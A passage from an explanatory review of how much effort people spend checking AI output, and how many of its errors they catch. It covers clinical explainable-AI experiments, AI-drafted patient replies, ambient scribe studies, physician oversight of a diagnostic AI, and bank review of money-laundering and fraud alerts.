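When the system's uncertainty was high, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less and took about 50% longer (an extra 0.131 on a base of 0.260; the paper gives no unit). A designer would hope for these responses. However, the images with high uncertainty were probably harder for people as well, so some participants might have slowed down even if they had seen no number.

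The claims about high confidence are less well supported. The paper's abstract says high scores "substantially increased trust", but the increase in the table is not significant. The abstract also attributes a loss of accuracy to overreliance, but the accuracy figures look misprinted. The table lists the low-confidence effect of −0.087 as not significant and the high-confidence effect of −0.015 as significant. Both can be right only if the uncertainty around the low-confidence result is about 30 times larger, yet for the other three outcomes the two uncertainties are nearly equal. Swapping the two effects would fix the problem, and high confidence would then have cut accuracy by almost nine percentage points. Swapping the two p-values would also fix it, but then low confidence would have caused that drop. Until someone corrects the table, it can't show whether high confidence scores made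 clinicians less accurate.

The same team's companion paper in *Applied Ergonomics*, *The impact of AI explanations on clinicians’ trust and diagnostic accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2025), also had 28 clinician participants. The team concludes that more explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis. Behavioural measures of trust and performance did not depend on age, gender or experience, but in the cognitive load paper, older participants reported less mental demand and stress than younger ones.

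### Why medical students found explanations so helpful

An earlier experiment found much larger benefits. Herm (2023), in *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load*, recruited 271 medical students and analysed the answers of 246 after removing careless or implausible responses. Each student judged six chest X-rays for COVID-19, one without an explanation and five with a different type of explanation each, and rated the mental effort from 1 to 7.

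| Explanation | Median effort | Correct | Mean time (seconds) | Mental efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 72.6 | −0.34 |
| How the model works in general | 5 | 55% | 51.7 | −0.15 |
| What change to the image would change the answer | 5 | 65% | 49.8 | −0.11 |
| Similar images with similar results | 4 | 68% | 60.1 | −0.08 |
| Why the model did not give the other answer | 3 | 81% | 38.9 | 0.23 |
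| Which parts of the image the model relied on | 2 | 87% | 34.5 | 0.34 |

Mental efficiency combines the other three measures. The original version, from the educational psychologist Fred Paas and his colleagues, puts performance and effort on a common scale, subtracts effort from performance and divides by √2. On a graph of performance against effort, the result is the distance from the line where the two are equal. Herm's version multiplies performance by task time, with the time scale reversed so that faster is better, before subtracting effort. A positive value means that people did better than expected for their effort.

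This is a reasonable way to rate teaching materials, but for review it has the same weakness as workload questionnaires and completion times, because a student who accepts the highlighted area without looking at the rest of the lung does well on both. Such a student will usually be right if the model usually is, and Herm's model classified 96% of its validation images correctly. Herm acknowledges that short task times can indicate over-reliance.

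Without an explanation, the students did no better than chance. They could hardly check the model, so the highlighted areas probably worked more like a strong hint. Most participants in the breast cancer experiment could already read the images without AI, which may be why fuller explanations had little effect on their mental demand.

Other studies also suggest that expertise matters. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, doctors who did not specialise in reading such images gained considerably from correct, explained advice. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023), clinicians with less expertise found the tool more helpful even without an explanation. Adding one did not significantly improve satisfaction, trust or understanding. It may have helped when clinicians felt unsure how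 to proceed, but the effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.056).

### Acceptance, wording and familiarity

Some poor results may come from badly designed explanations. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* asked 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products to make decisions on six written cases. They saw the AI's result alone, the result with SHAP values, or an explanation in clinical terms. Clinicians accepted the advice more readily with the clinical explanation than with either alternative, and acceptance correlated with trust, satisfaction and usability ratings. Greater acceptance is a practical gain because good advice helps patients only if doctors follow it.

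Part of that gain could come from the wording. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another method, Occlusion-1, among medical students and members of the public. People found Occlusion-1 easier to understand and trusted it more. But when the researchers separated content from format, the only clear advantage was for Occlusion-1 as text over SHAP as a chart. Participants seem to have preferred text to charts, whatever the content.

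For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care. Half of the 14 thought that explanations could relieve cognitive overload or prompt a safety check. They saw more need for explanations in complicated cases and among junior staff, and little need for them in routine decisions such as allocating a bed. The researchers conclude that explanations help to establish trust in a new tool and matter less as users become familiar with it.

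That conclusion is plausible, but nobody followed the clinicians over time. Eleven had used only non-AI decision support and the other three had used no computer-based support, so they mostly described how they expected to behave.

In the interviews, participants also saw correct warnings that a patient would deteriorate, each with reasons from two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's main reason matched the vital sign behind the warning, but none of the second method's reasons did. The mismatch did not bother the clinicians much, as long as the warning was right. A senior nurse said that even with a poor explanation, it was up to staff to "rule out what's going on with the patient". For her, the alert was a prompt to go to the bedside, and a list of reasons would have changed little.

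### Do explanations help reviewers catch mistakes?

Higher acceptance of AI recommendations can hide worse checking. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right, and a persuasive explanation raises acceptance from 70% to 90% for right and wrong recommendations alike. Clinicians now accept 81 right recommendations instead of 63, so patients may well be better off. But they also accept nine wrong ones instead of seven, which means they catch only one of the ten errors instead of three.

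Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran the most direct test of whether seeing inside a model helps people find its errors. In four experiments reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same flats and, with one exception, the same predictions. Some also saw the formula, with the weight it gave to each feature, while others saw only the prediction.

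The key test case was a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the flat much too high. People who could see the formula had the information to work this out, yet their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who couldn't see the formula. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices typical of the whole United States.

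Seeing a formula with only two features helped people predict the model's prices. But it did not lead them to follow the model more closely on ordinary flats, where they would have done better to accept its prices.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd layout. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before learning there was a model, and seeing the formula no longer did any harm. In the fourth, some participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared for them but returned for participants without the message.

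Overload is a good explanation for this pattern, though the experiments did not measure it directly. One result fits it less well, because people who saw an eight-feature formula were not clearly worse at catching the mistake than people who saw a two-feature one. However, in an unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight weights made the largest errors on ordinary flats. The participants were also online workers paid a dollar or two to judge flats, and a radiologist reading a scan knows far more about what an odd case looks like.

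Clinicians have nevertheless had similar trouble. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 received explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 did not. Diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model and explanations than without AI. Some of that gain must come from the predictions themselves, so it does not measure what the explanations added.

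The researchers also used models with a deliberate, systematic bias. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points when clinicians saw only the predictions. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy still fell by about nine points when clinicians also saw explanations. Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the explanations had not offset the harm.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes explanations that gave evidence of a model's bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this evidence, a clinician has to recognise that the model should not be using bone density and then discount its answer. This kind of bias is also a pattern across many patients, so it is hard to recognise from a few images seen one at a time.

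Doctors may also not consult the explanation when the AI's advice looks wrong. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive care doctors in a simulation suite (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 2024). The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation with four explanations and could change their doses. Some recommendations were deliberately dangerous.

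The doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe. Their gaze settled on it an average of 962 times in the unsafe scenarios and 704 times in the safe ones, and almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Their gaze settled on an explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice. This difference was not significant, but the study had too few doctors to rule out a real one. There was also no relation between how useful the doctors said an explanation was and how much they had looked at it.

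The experiment's design limits what it can prove about explanations in general. Each patient's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so reading them closely could not have exposed the danger. At most, the experiment suggests that doctors rejected advice by comparing the dose with their own judgement.

Some forms of explanation may work better than others. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of AI in medical imaging (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*). Several studies found improvements in both clinicians' opinions and objective results when explanations used similar cases or recognisable clinical concepts. Heat maps and other feature weights more often improved clinicians' opinions, and their effects on decisions or automation bias were less clear. The researchers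 call the evidence "methodologically fragile", so it's too early to replace all heat maps with similar cases.

### When the reviewer can check the explanation

An explanation lets a reviewer verify an answer if it leads to evidence that she can examine herself and that would look different if the answer were wrong. "Blood pressure 94 at 06:10, arm cuff" meets that test because the doctor can take the pressure again. "Blood pressure: +11" fails it because it shows how many points the model added for the reading, and she has no independent way to decide whether 11 was too many.

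An explanation that gives one reviewer useful evidence may only give another more to read. A radiologist can inspect the part of the lung that a heat map highlights and see that the shadow is a rib, but a student who can't interpret the shadow still has to rely on the model. Similar cases are useful evidence when their diagnoses came from a biopsy or another source independent of the model, and when the reviewer knows which resemblances matter. Confidence scores never provide such evidence, though a calibrated score can help a reviewer spend her time on the doubtful cases. Fraud analysts and lenders often have a harder time than either the radiologist or the student, because the reasons they receive may not lead to anything they can inspect.

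Checking the evidence also has to be quicker than reviewing the case from scratch. A mark on a small tumour in a large scan could save a radiologist a long search. On a single ultrasound image, she may have already found the lump, in which case the mark is one more thing to assess.

Whether an explanation is worth reading depends on how many more errors it helps people catch. If each one takes 30 seconds to read, a reviewer spends 50 minutes on explanations for 100 cases. If the system is wrong in five of those cases, she might catch two of the errors without help. If the explanations help her catch a third, the 50 minutes have prevented one more mistake, which may be worthwhile in a cancer clinic. If she still catches only two, the time was wasted, even if she liked the explanations.

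## Checking messages, notes and diagnoses written by AI

A reply or note drafted by AI gives clinicians more to read but can save them from writing it themselves. Clinicians who use these drafts usually report feeling less burdened. Evidence that the drafts save time is weaker, and few studies have counted the errors that clinicians let through.

### When a draft saves time

Suppose a clinician answers messages from patients, and software drafts every reply. She reads every draft, edits and sends a share u of them, and writes the other replies herself. Her average time per reply is:

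Reading time + u × editing time + (1 − u) × writing time

Without drafts, every reply takes the full writing time. Drafting therefore saves time only when:

u × (writing time − editing time) > reading time

The left side is her average gain per reply, counting all her replies, from the drafts she uses, and the right side is what she spends on reading each draft, whether or not it is useful.

If a clinician takes 180 seconds to write a reply and 60 seconds to edit an AI draft, each draft she uses saves her 120 seconds. If she uses 19.4% of drafts, the rate researchers found in New York, the average saving is about 23 seconds per reply. Drafting then saves time only if she can read a draft in less than 23 seconds. At four words a second, she could read about 93 words in that time, with none left to open the patient's record.

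The table shows the share of drafts she would have to use to break even, with writing still at 180 seconds.

| Reading time per draft | If editing takes 60 seconds | If editing takes 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8% | 17% |
| 20 seconds | 17% | 33% |
| 40 seconds | 33% | 67% |
| 60 seconds | 50% | 100% |

If editing takes as long as writing, drafts waste time however many of them she uses.

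The rule accounts for time but not quality. It counts checking a draft's facts against the record as editing time, so drafting looks more efficient when a clinician skips that check. The rule also assumes that she reads every draft in full. If she can reject a poor one at a glance, the average reading time falls, and drafting can still save time when she uses fewer of the drafts.

### Drafted replies to patients

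TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* covers the New York study, in which Soumik Mandal and colleagues at NYU analysed more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. Audit logs, the software's records of who did what, showed that 75 professionals used 19.4% of the AI drafts overall. The rate rose from 12% to about 20% as the tool improved.

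Replies that started from a draft took about 7% less time, or roughly 20 seconds less. If that figure includes reading the draft, the saving averages just under four seconds across all replies. Spending more than about five seconds on each unused draft would cancel that saving. The clinicians chose which drafts to use and may have picked those for easy messages, so the drafts may not have caused the whole saving.

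The researchers could not tell for certain whether clinicians read the drafts they didn't use. They estimate that reading a draft adds 135% to the time spent reading the patient's message. For a message that takes 20 seconds to read, the draft would add 27 seconds, which is over the limit in the invented example. Drafts also appeared when clinicians did not intend to use them. The researchers suggest generating drafts only for the kinds of message where clinicians are most likely to want one.

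TechTarget reports that the AI drafts allowed support staff to handle more of the messages, which could reduce doctors' work even if replies took just as long to write. Doctors preferred concise, neutral drafts and support staff preferred warmer ones, so a single style will probably suit one group less well.

Clinicians can also feel relief while using few of the drafts. Gong and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Garcia and colleagues gave 162 physicians drafts written by GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. Adoption was about 20%, similar to New York, yet the average task load score fell from 61 to 47 over five weeks. The study had no control group, and 30% of participants did not answer the follow-up survey.

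Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves would take. But the researchers inferred the amount of editing from the text and have left timing it to future work.

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages. A language model searched the draft for a match to each sentence of the clinician's reply. A sentence without a match counted as text the clinician would have to add, and leftover text in the draft counted as text to delete.

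Suppose a clinician's reply has four sentences, the draft has ten, and one sentence matches. The draft contains 25% of what the clinician wanted (its recall), and 10% of the draft is worth keeping (its precision). The researchers take the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.25 × 0.10 / (0.25 + 0.10), which is about 0.14. If adding and deleting text take equal effort, they interpret this score as the share of editing work that the draft saves.

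The real drafts did about as badly. On messages that paid experts had answered without the usual time pressure, small models with minimal instructions had an average recall of 26%, a precision of 7% and a combined score of 0.10. The best training methods raised the score to 0.14. The drafts tended to cover the right kinds of topic, such as test results or follow-up plans, but say different things about them. They scored 0.58 when the researchers compared only the kinds of topic covered.

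These scores probably overstate the editing. A clinician may keep a sound sentence in a draft even if she would never have written it herself. Deleting a paragraph also takes only a second or two, much less time than writing one. Two good doctors can answer the same patient differently, which is why Seegmiller and colleagues collected three expert replies to each of 40 messages for comparison. However, the scores leave out the time needed to read the draft and check its facts.

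The researchers also tested the drafts on only three small sets, of 300, 100 and 300 messages. About 144,000 of the 146,000 conversations Dartmouth mentions were training data.

In one example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she felt constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Better wording would not have fixed the draft. Seegmiller and colleagues report that the models were particularly weak at asking patients for more information.

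Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that a draft will help substantially only when the physician has to edit less than 30% of it. If 75% needs editing, he thinks starting from scratch may be quicker.

How much editing a draft needs also depends on the system that wrote it. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages from cancer patients. They thought drafts from two models managed by the institution would need less editing than those from Epic, the maker of the record system. The institution's models were rated higher mostly on completeness and empathy, and the gap in correctness was smaller. The clinicians were estimating the editing effort, though, and they still had occasional concerns about the medical recommendations.

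Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how often physicians catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies, using 20 physicians and 18 patient messages. Four of the messages came with drafts that contained errors, and the physicians missed about two-thirds of these erroneous drafts. If a clinic's reviewers missed the same share in 1,000 drafts, 20 of which contained errors, about 13 patients would receive a reply with a mistake. The share missed in practice could be lower, because the physicians in the test didn't know the patients. It could also be higher, because reviewers have less reason to look for errors when they appear in one draft out of 50 rather than four out of 18.

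### Notes written by ambient scribes

Most research on the workload of reviewing AI text concerns ambient scribes. Gong and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of 2,885 health professionals in August 2026, including 13 studies of scribes, and combined results where at least two studies had measured the same thing. They found no validated measure of verification burden, so the results concern how clinicians felt and how long they spent on notes.

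| Outcome | Studies | Combined effect | 95% confidence interval | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2 | −1.29 SD | −3.64 to 1.07 | Very low |
| Temporal demand | 2 | −1.46 SD | −2.81 to −0.11 | Low |
| Effort | 2 | −1.29 SD | −2.16 to −0.42 | Moderate |
| Documentation time | 2 | −0.24 SD | −1.10 to 0.61 | Low |
| Work exhaustion | 3 | −0.35 points | −0.58 to −0.12 | Low |
| Burnout | 3 | Odds ratio 0.47 | 0.25 to 0.86 | Low |

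SD stands for standard deviation, a unit that lets researchers combine results from questionnaires with different scales. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no change in burnout. The ratio of 0.47 corresponds to about 180 fewer burnt-out clinicians per 1,000, with an interval from 38 to 300.

All six effects favour the scribes, but the intervals for mental demand and documentation time include zero. The intervals are wide because there are so few studies. For results based on only two studies, the cautious method that Gong and colleagues chose multiplies the standard error by 12.7, while the conventional method multiplies it by 1.96. The conventional method would have made all four of these results statistically significant. The cautious method seems right here, since two studies provide very little information about how much the effect varies between hospitals.

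For the outcomes with three studies, Gong and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting is likely to fall. For burnout, it runs from an odds ratio of 0.06 to 3.82. At the next hospital to buy a scribe, the odds of burnout could therefore fall by as much as 94% or almost quadruple.

The evidence for reduced cognitive workload deserves less confidence than its "moderate" rating suggests. Gong and colleagues write that they did not mark it down for risk of bias, partly because two randomized trials support it. But neither trial contributed to the three workload results in their summary table. Those results come from two before-and-after studies without control groups, both of which Gong and colleagues judged to be at serious risk of bias. In the table, they list the risk as serious and rate only the evidence on effort as moderate. Mental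 demand, the closest of the three measures to cognitive load, has the lowest rating.

Gong and colleagues also mistakenly describe all the combined results as coming from scribes, but the work exhaustion result includes Garcia's study of drafted messages. In a crossover study by Hudson and colleagues (2025), 40 clinicians worked both with and without a scribe, and total workload fell from 221.2 without it to 118.2 with it. Gong and colleagues correctly give this as a fall of 46.6% in the main text, but as 60.7% in one table.

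The participants were mostly volunteers and early adopters in American outpatient clinics, and researchers typically followed them for 8 to 12 weeks. People who volunteer for a scribe may dislike writing notes more than their colleagues do and so have more to gain. Most studies also tested one of two products, Abridge and DAX Copilot. One of the two studies that produced the workload results took place at Sutter Health, an investor in Abridge. The largest improvements came from simulations with seven and eight doctors.

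In a study of 46 clinicians by Duggan and colleagues (2025), users also had mixed experiences with a scribe, though they rated its usability well overall. The review's pooled results don't apply to other kinds of AI, such as tools that read scans. One of those tools lengthened reading times.

### Trials and an emergency department rollout

The two randomized trials compare groups assigned by chance, rather than volunteers before and after they started using a scribe. Gong and colleagues report that Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of working. Scores on a four-question task load scale fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla. Documentation time fell by 9.5% with Nabla but did not change significantly with DAX, despite the larger fall in reported load. The difference between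 the two products could be due to chance.

It's hard to tell how large those falls are. Gong and colleagues treat them as points out of 100. But if Lukac's team added the four answers together instead of averaging them, the scale would run to 400, and a fall of 39.9 would equal about ten points out of 100. That improvement just reaches the smallest difference that Gong and colleagues regard as meaningful.

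In the other trial, Afshar and colleagues (2025) gave 66 practitioners the Abridge scribe at different times over 24 weeks, in random order, and used those still waiting as a comparison. A combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Participants in such trials know whether they have a scribe, so hope or enthusiasm can affect their answers. According to Gong and colleagues, neither trial measured note accuracy or patient safety.

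The best information on editing time comes from emergency care. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) studied 315,242 notes from 14 emergency departments in one American health system. Clinicians used Abridge, an AI documentation tool, for 8.6% of the notes. The researchers compared each clinician's AI notes with the same clinician's other notes so that differences between enthusiastic and reluctant users would not distort the result.

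The AI scribe made no measurable difference to the time clinicians spent actively editing notes. Among 164 clinicians, the median was 19.2 minutes for AI notes and 18.4 minutes for conventional ones. The median within-clinician difference was about ten seconds, with an interval from one minute less with AI to one and a half minutes more.

The scribe may still have saved time, because the researchers started the clock only once a first draft existed, whether the software or the clinician had produced it. Clinicians spent as long revising the AI's text as their own, but neither figure includes the time it takes a clinician to compose or dictate a first draft. The study therefore helps to estimate the editing time in the break-even rule but leaves out most of the writing time.

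Other results were more encouraging. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per AI note and finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients who stayed in hospital and 6 hours earlier for those who went home. AI notes were about half as likely to contain text copied from older notes, a common way for outdated facts to spread through a record. Patients gave clinicians the top mark for listening in 82% of visits with the scribe and 77% of other visits.

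Reported workload fell by 40 points, from 72 to 32 out of 100, but only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the survey before the rollout and 15 after it. The two groups were largely different people, and all 15 later respondents were scribe users. The published confidence interval, from 30 to 50 points, accounts for chance differences between small groups, but not for the possibility that clinicians who disliked the scribe had stopped using it or ignored the survey.

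The clinicians also chose when to use the scribe, and the median user used it for 16% of notes during the study. Kashiouris and colleagues suggest that some reserved it for patients who could clearly describe what had happened, and avoided it for interrupted or multilingual conversations. If so, a hospital that required the scribe for every patient might see longer editing times. Use had grown by about a year after the rollout, when 202 of 414 clinicians were active users and 77% of those used the scribe for more than 40% of their notes.

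Kashiouris and colleagues did not check whether the notes were accurate or complete, so the equal editing times are difficult to interpret. Clinicians may have reviewed the AI's text as carefully as their own, or they may have spent the time on style and missed factual errors.

### Physicians overseeing a diagnostic AI

Google has tested an arrangement in which the reviewing doctor, unlike a doctor using a scribe, did not attend the consultation. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) had an AI system interview patients by text about their symptoms without giving them individual medical advice. A second AI component checked each message for advice before it went out. The system then wrote a medical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

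A physician later reviewed the transcript, the note and the message side by side on a screen. The physician could edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor consulted the AI, an early-career physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all under the same ban on giving advice. The 20 reviewing physicians did not know whether a human or the AI had conducted each interview.

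Review took about 60% as long as a full text consultation by a physician, but the consultation time comes from an earlier study, and differences in the doctors or cases could explain part of the gap. The reviewers also declined to send the AI's message in four of the 60 scenarios. If each of those led to a full consultation, the average time would rise to about 67% of a full consultation. Reviewing the AI's work took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' work, probably because the AI wrote much longer notes.

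The physicians' edits rarely improved the AI's diagnoses. Independent doctors compared the diagnoses before and after editing and found that the edits improved them in four of the 60 scenarios (6.7%), made no difference in 43 and made them worse in 13 (21.7%). Edits helped more often when the first version came from a human clinician, in 20% of scenarios for the early-career physicians and 17% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

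Part of the explanation is that the AI's diagnoses needed less correction. According to an automatic rating, its leading diagnosis was right in 82% of scenarios, compared with 53% for the early-career physicians and 63% for the other group. When a diagnosis is already good, a change is more likely to make it worse. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that extreme ratings tend to move towards the average when someone rates the work again.

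Besides checking the diagnosis, the reviewers consistently corrected invented details in the notes, and they often added tests or told the patient to seek more urgent care. A rating of the diagnosis does not measure these changes. But the independent doctors judged that the reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43% of cases.

The study made the reviewers' job harder in some ways. They had no training in it, couldn't contact the patient directly, and didn't know what tests or services the imaginary clinic offered. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, owned its shares, or collaborated with its staff, so an independent repetition would be valuable. It should include full consultations in the same experiment to measure how much time review saves.

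Seven of the reviewers later completed an adapted version of the NASA Task Load Index and gave interviews. They found editing mentally demanding. They were writing for several readers, including the patient, other clinicians and billing staff, and often had to shorten the AI's assessment and plan. They also wanted the patient's history in bullet points instead of the one large paragraph the AI tended to produce. Only seven people answered, and they did so from memory, so the ratings can't show whether reviewing the AI's work was harder than reviewing a colleague's.

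Bainbridge's objection applies more strongly to this arrangement than to scribes. A doctor who examined the patient can remember a wince that the note omits. Google's reviewers had only the transcript the AI had worked from, so if the AI had failed to ask a question, they had no answer to check. The interview covered 64% of the warning signs on a checklist for each case, more than either human group managed. No good doctor would ask about every item, but the reviewer still had to decide whether a missing answer mattered.

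### How effort can fall while errors pass

A doctor writing a note has to recall the conversation, decide what matters and put it in order. An AI draft does much of this for her, so her effort can fall even if she checks every line. It falls further if she doesn't check, and a workload questionnaire doesn't measure the errors she misses.

Suppose two doctors each receive the same 20 draft notes, three of which contain an error. The first compares every note with the transcript, spends four minutes on each and finds all three errors. The second reads each note for a minute to see whether it makes sense and finds one error. She finishes an hour earlier, types less and feels less tired. She would score better on workload, editing time and how promptly notes are completed, the main measures in the scribe studies.

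Polished prose makes it easy to work as she does, and missing information is even harder to notice than a wrong statement. A doctor can question a wrong drug dose because it appears in the draft. The draft about nausea and diet made sense as it stood, so the physician had to think about the patient from the beginning to notice that it should have included a question about pregnancy. That thinking is much of the work a draft is meant to save.

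Working hard doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch a doubtful diagnosis either. Google's reviewers found their task demanding, but much of their editing went into shortening long notes and adapting them for different readers.

A study could show why effort falls by measuring both doctors' workload and how many planted errors they catch. It would also need a comparison group that writes notes without AI drafts, since doctors make mistakes in their own notes. If effort fell and the final notes were at least as accurate as the comparison group's, the software would have removed work that patients did not need. If accuracy fell too, some of the apparent saving would have come from doctors skipping checks.

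## Reviewing flagged transactions and loan applications

Bank staff review AI-flagged payments and AI loan recommendations, both of which resemble clinical alerts. In experiments with fraud analysts, a risk score made review faster, while explanations slowed it down without improving decisions. Explanations helped loan evaluators at a Chinese lender, but only when the evaluators also had plenty of information about the applicant. Money-laundering investigators may have the heaviest review workload, but there is much less evidence about them.

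### From an alert to a report

Anti-money-laundering software usually raises alerts by comparing payments with known patterns of illicit behaviour, according to a paper from Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks. Some systems also check whether a customer's behaviour has changed. A rule might trigger an alert when someone makes several cash deposits just below a reporting limit. A model might give the invented building firm's £9,400 payment a high score because the payee is new and the amount is unusual.

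The bank then works through these steps:

1. A first-level reviewer looks at the account history, earlier alerts and the payee, then closes the alert with a written reason or passes it on.
2. An investigator opens a case and digs further, perhaps with help from the team that vets customers.
3. The bank decides whether the case is suspicious enough to report.
4. If it is, someone writes an account of the suspicion and sends it to the national financial intelligence unit, which passes reports on to law enforcement.

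Investigators spend part of their effort on writing even when the bank reports nothing. Sidley's *FinCEN Looks to Financial Industry for Comment on Burden Imposed* (2020) explains that FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports, treats record-keeping for unreported cases as a separate stage. Investigators write these records for a regulator who may open the file months later and ask why they didn't report the payment.

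### What counts as a false positive

In a bank, a false positive is usually an alert that didn't lead to a report, whereas in a hospital it is an alert about a patient who doesn't have the disease. In a diagram of the standard process by the consulting firm PwC (2019), an alert that the investigator considers "not suspicious" becomes a false positive and receives no further work. The customer may still be laundering money behind a good cover story. Filing a report doesn't prove laundering either, because the report only records a suspicion.

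This definition mixes the model's mistakes with the reviewers'. Suppose 60 of 1,000 alerts concern real laundering. Careful investigators report 50 of them and nothing else, so the bank records 950 false positives, or 95%. If the team falls behind and reports only 25, the recorded rate rises to 97.5%. The model looks worse although it has not changed, and the bank counts 35 alerts about real laundering as false positives.

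A bank that trains a new model on reviewers' past decisions can repeat their mistakes. If overworked staff used to dismiss a certain type of suspicious payment, the model learns to rank that type low, and future reviewers see less of it.

### The claim that 90–95% of alerts are false

Vendors and consultants often state that 90–95% of money-laundering alerts are false positives. An early example is Furst's *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a 2017 guest post on a software vendor's blog. It attributes the figure to "a report issued by PricewaterhouseCoopers", a firm that advises banks on the problem, but does not give the report's title, year or number of banks. The figure therefore cannot be traced to a count that anyone could check.

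The figure now circulates alongside newer ones. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring*, another vendor's post, cites McKinsey for a false-positive rate above 90% and Everest Group for 85–90%. It puts a first-level review at 30 to 45 minutes and estimates that reviewers handling 1,000 alerts a day spend 450 to 712.5 hours on innocent activity. Those totals are 90% of 500 hours and 95% of 750 hours, so the estimate uses the older 90–95% range even though the post also cites 85–90%.

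Swift's paper is more candid and describes performance data as difficult to collate. It puts false positives at roughly 70–95% and the share of alerts that become reports at 2–10%. These ranges don't match if a false positive is any alert that doesn't become a report, because 90–98% of alerts would then be false positives. The figures may come from different banks, or some may exclude alerts that reviewers referred to the customer-vetting team. Swift adds that less than 10% of reports are of immediate use to law enforcement, so 1,000 alerts would produce 20 to 100 reports, with fewer than ten immediately useful.

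FinCEN offered little official data on alerts. Money Laundering News' *Federal Register Notice Implicates Debate Over BSA Reporting Burden* lists the six stages of suspicious activity reporting that FinCEN identified in 2020. The agency estimated costs for only the last three, leaving out running the monitoring system, reviewing alerts and turning alerts into cases. FinCEN said it lacked the information to include them, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN's Suspicious Activity Report Renewal Notice Seeks Public Comment*. The safest conclusion is that most alerts end without a report and that nobody has published a reliable rate for banks in general.

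The same gap makes it hard to say how long a report takes. FinCEN estimates 1.98 hours. SIFMA's *Joint Trades to FinCEN*, from a group of trade associations, cites an industry survey that found 21.41 hours. Banks have an interest in a high number, but the two figures may also measure different work. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* says the official estimate covers producing, reviewing and filing the report, so it may exclude time spent on alerts. If each alert takes 20 minutes and one in 20 leads to a report, the bank spends 6.7 hours on alerts per report. If only one in 50 does, it spends 16.7 hours, which would account for most of the difference.

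### What an explanation costs across 1,000 alerts

At 20 minutes each, 1,000 alerts take about 333 hours to review. If each alert comes with an explanation that takes three minutes to read, the total rises by 50 hours, or 15%. The explanations save time overall only if they reduce searching by more than three minutes per alert on average.

That average may include many alerts that need almost no searching, because the reviewer recognises the payment as a salary or a house purchase. If 600 of the 1,000 are like that and the reviewer reads every explanation, the explanations have to save 7.5 minutes on each of the other 400 alerts to break even. Showing an explanation only when the reviewer asks would cut the reading time to 20 hours, so saving three minutes on each difficult alert would be enough.

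An explanation that saves no time could still be worth 50 hours if it helped investigators find more money laundering. Two experiments tested whether explanations help people find more fraud.

### Fraud analysts with scores and explanations

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with three professional analysts who reviewed card payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model approved or declined the clear cases, and the analysts reviewed the uncertain ones. They first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation listing the six features that had most influenced the score. The explanations came from the methods SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter.

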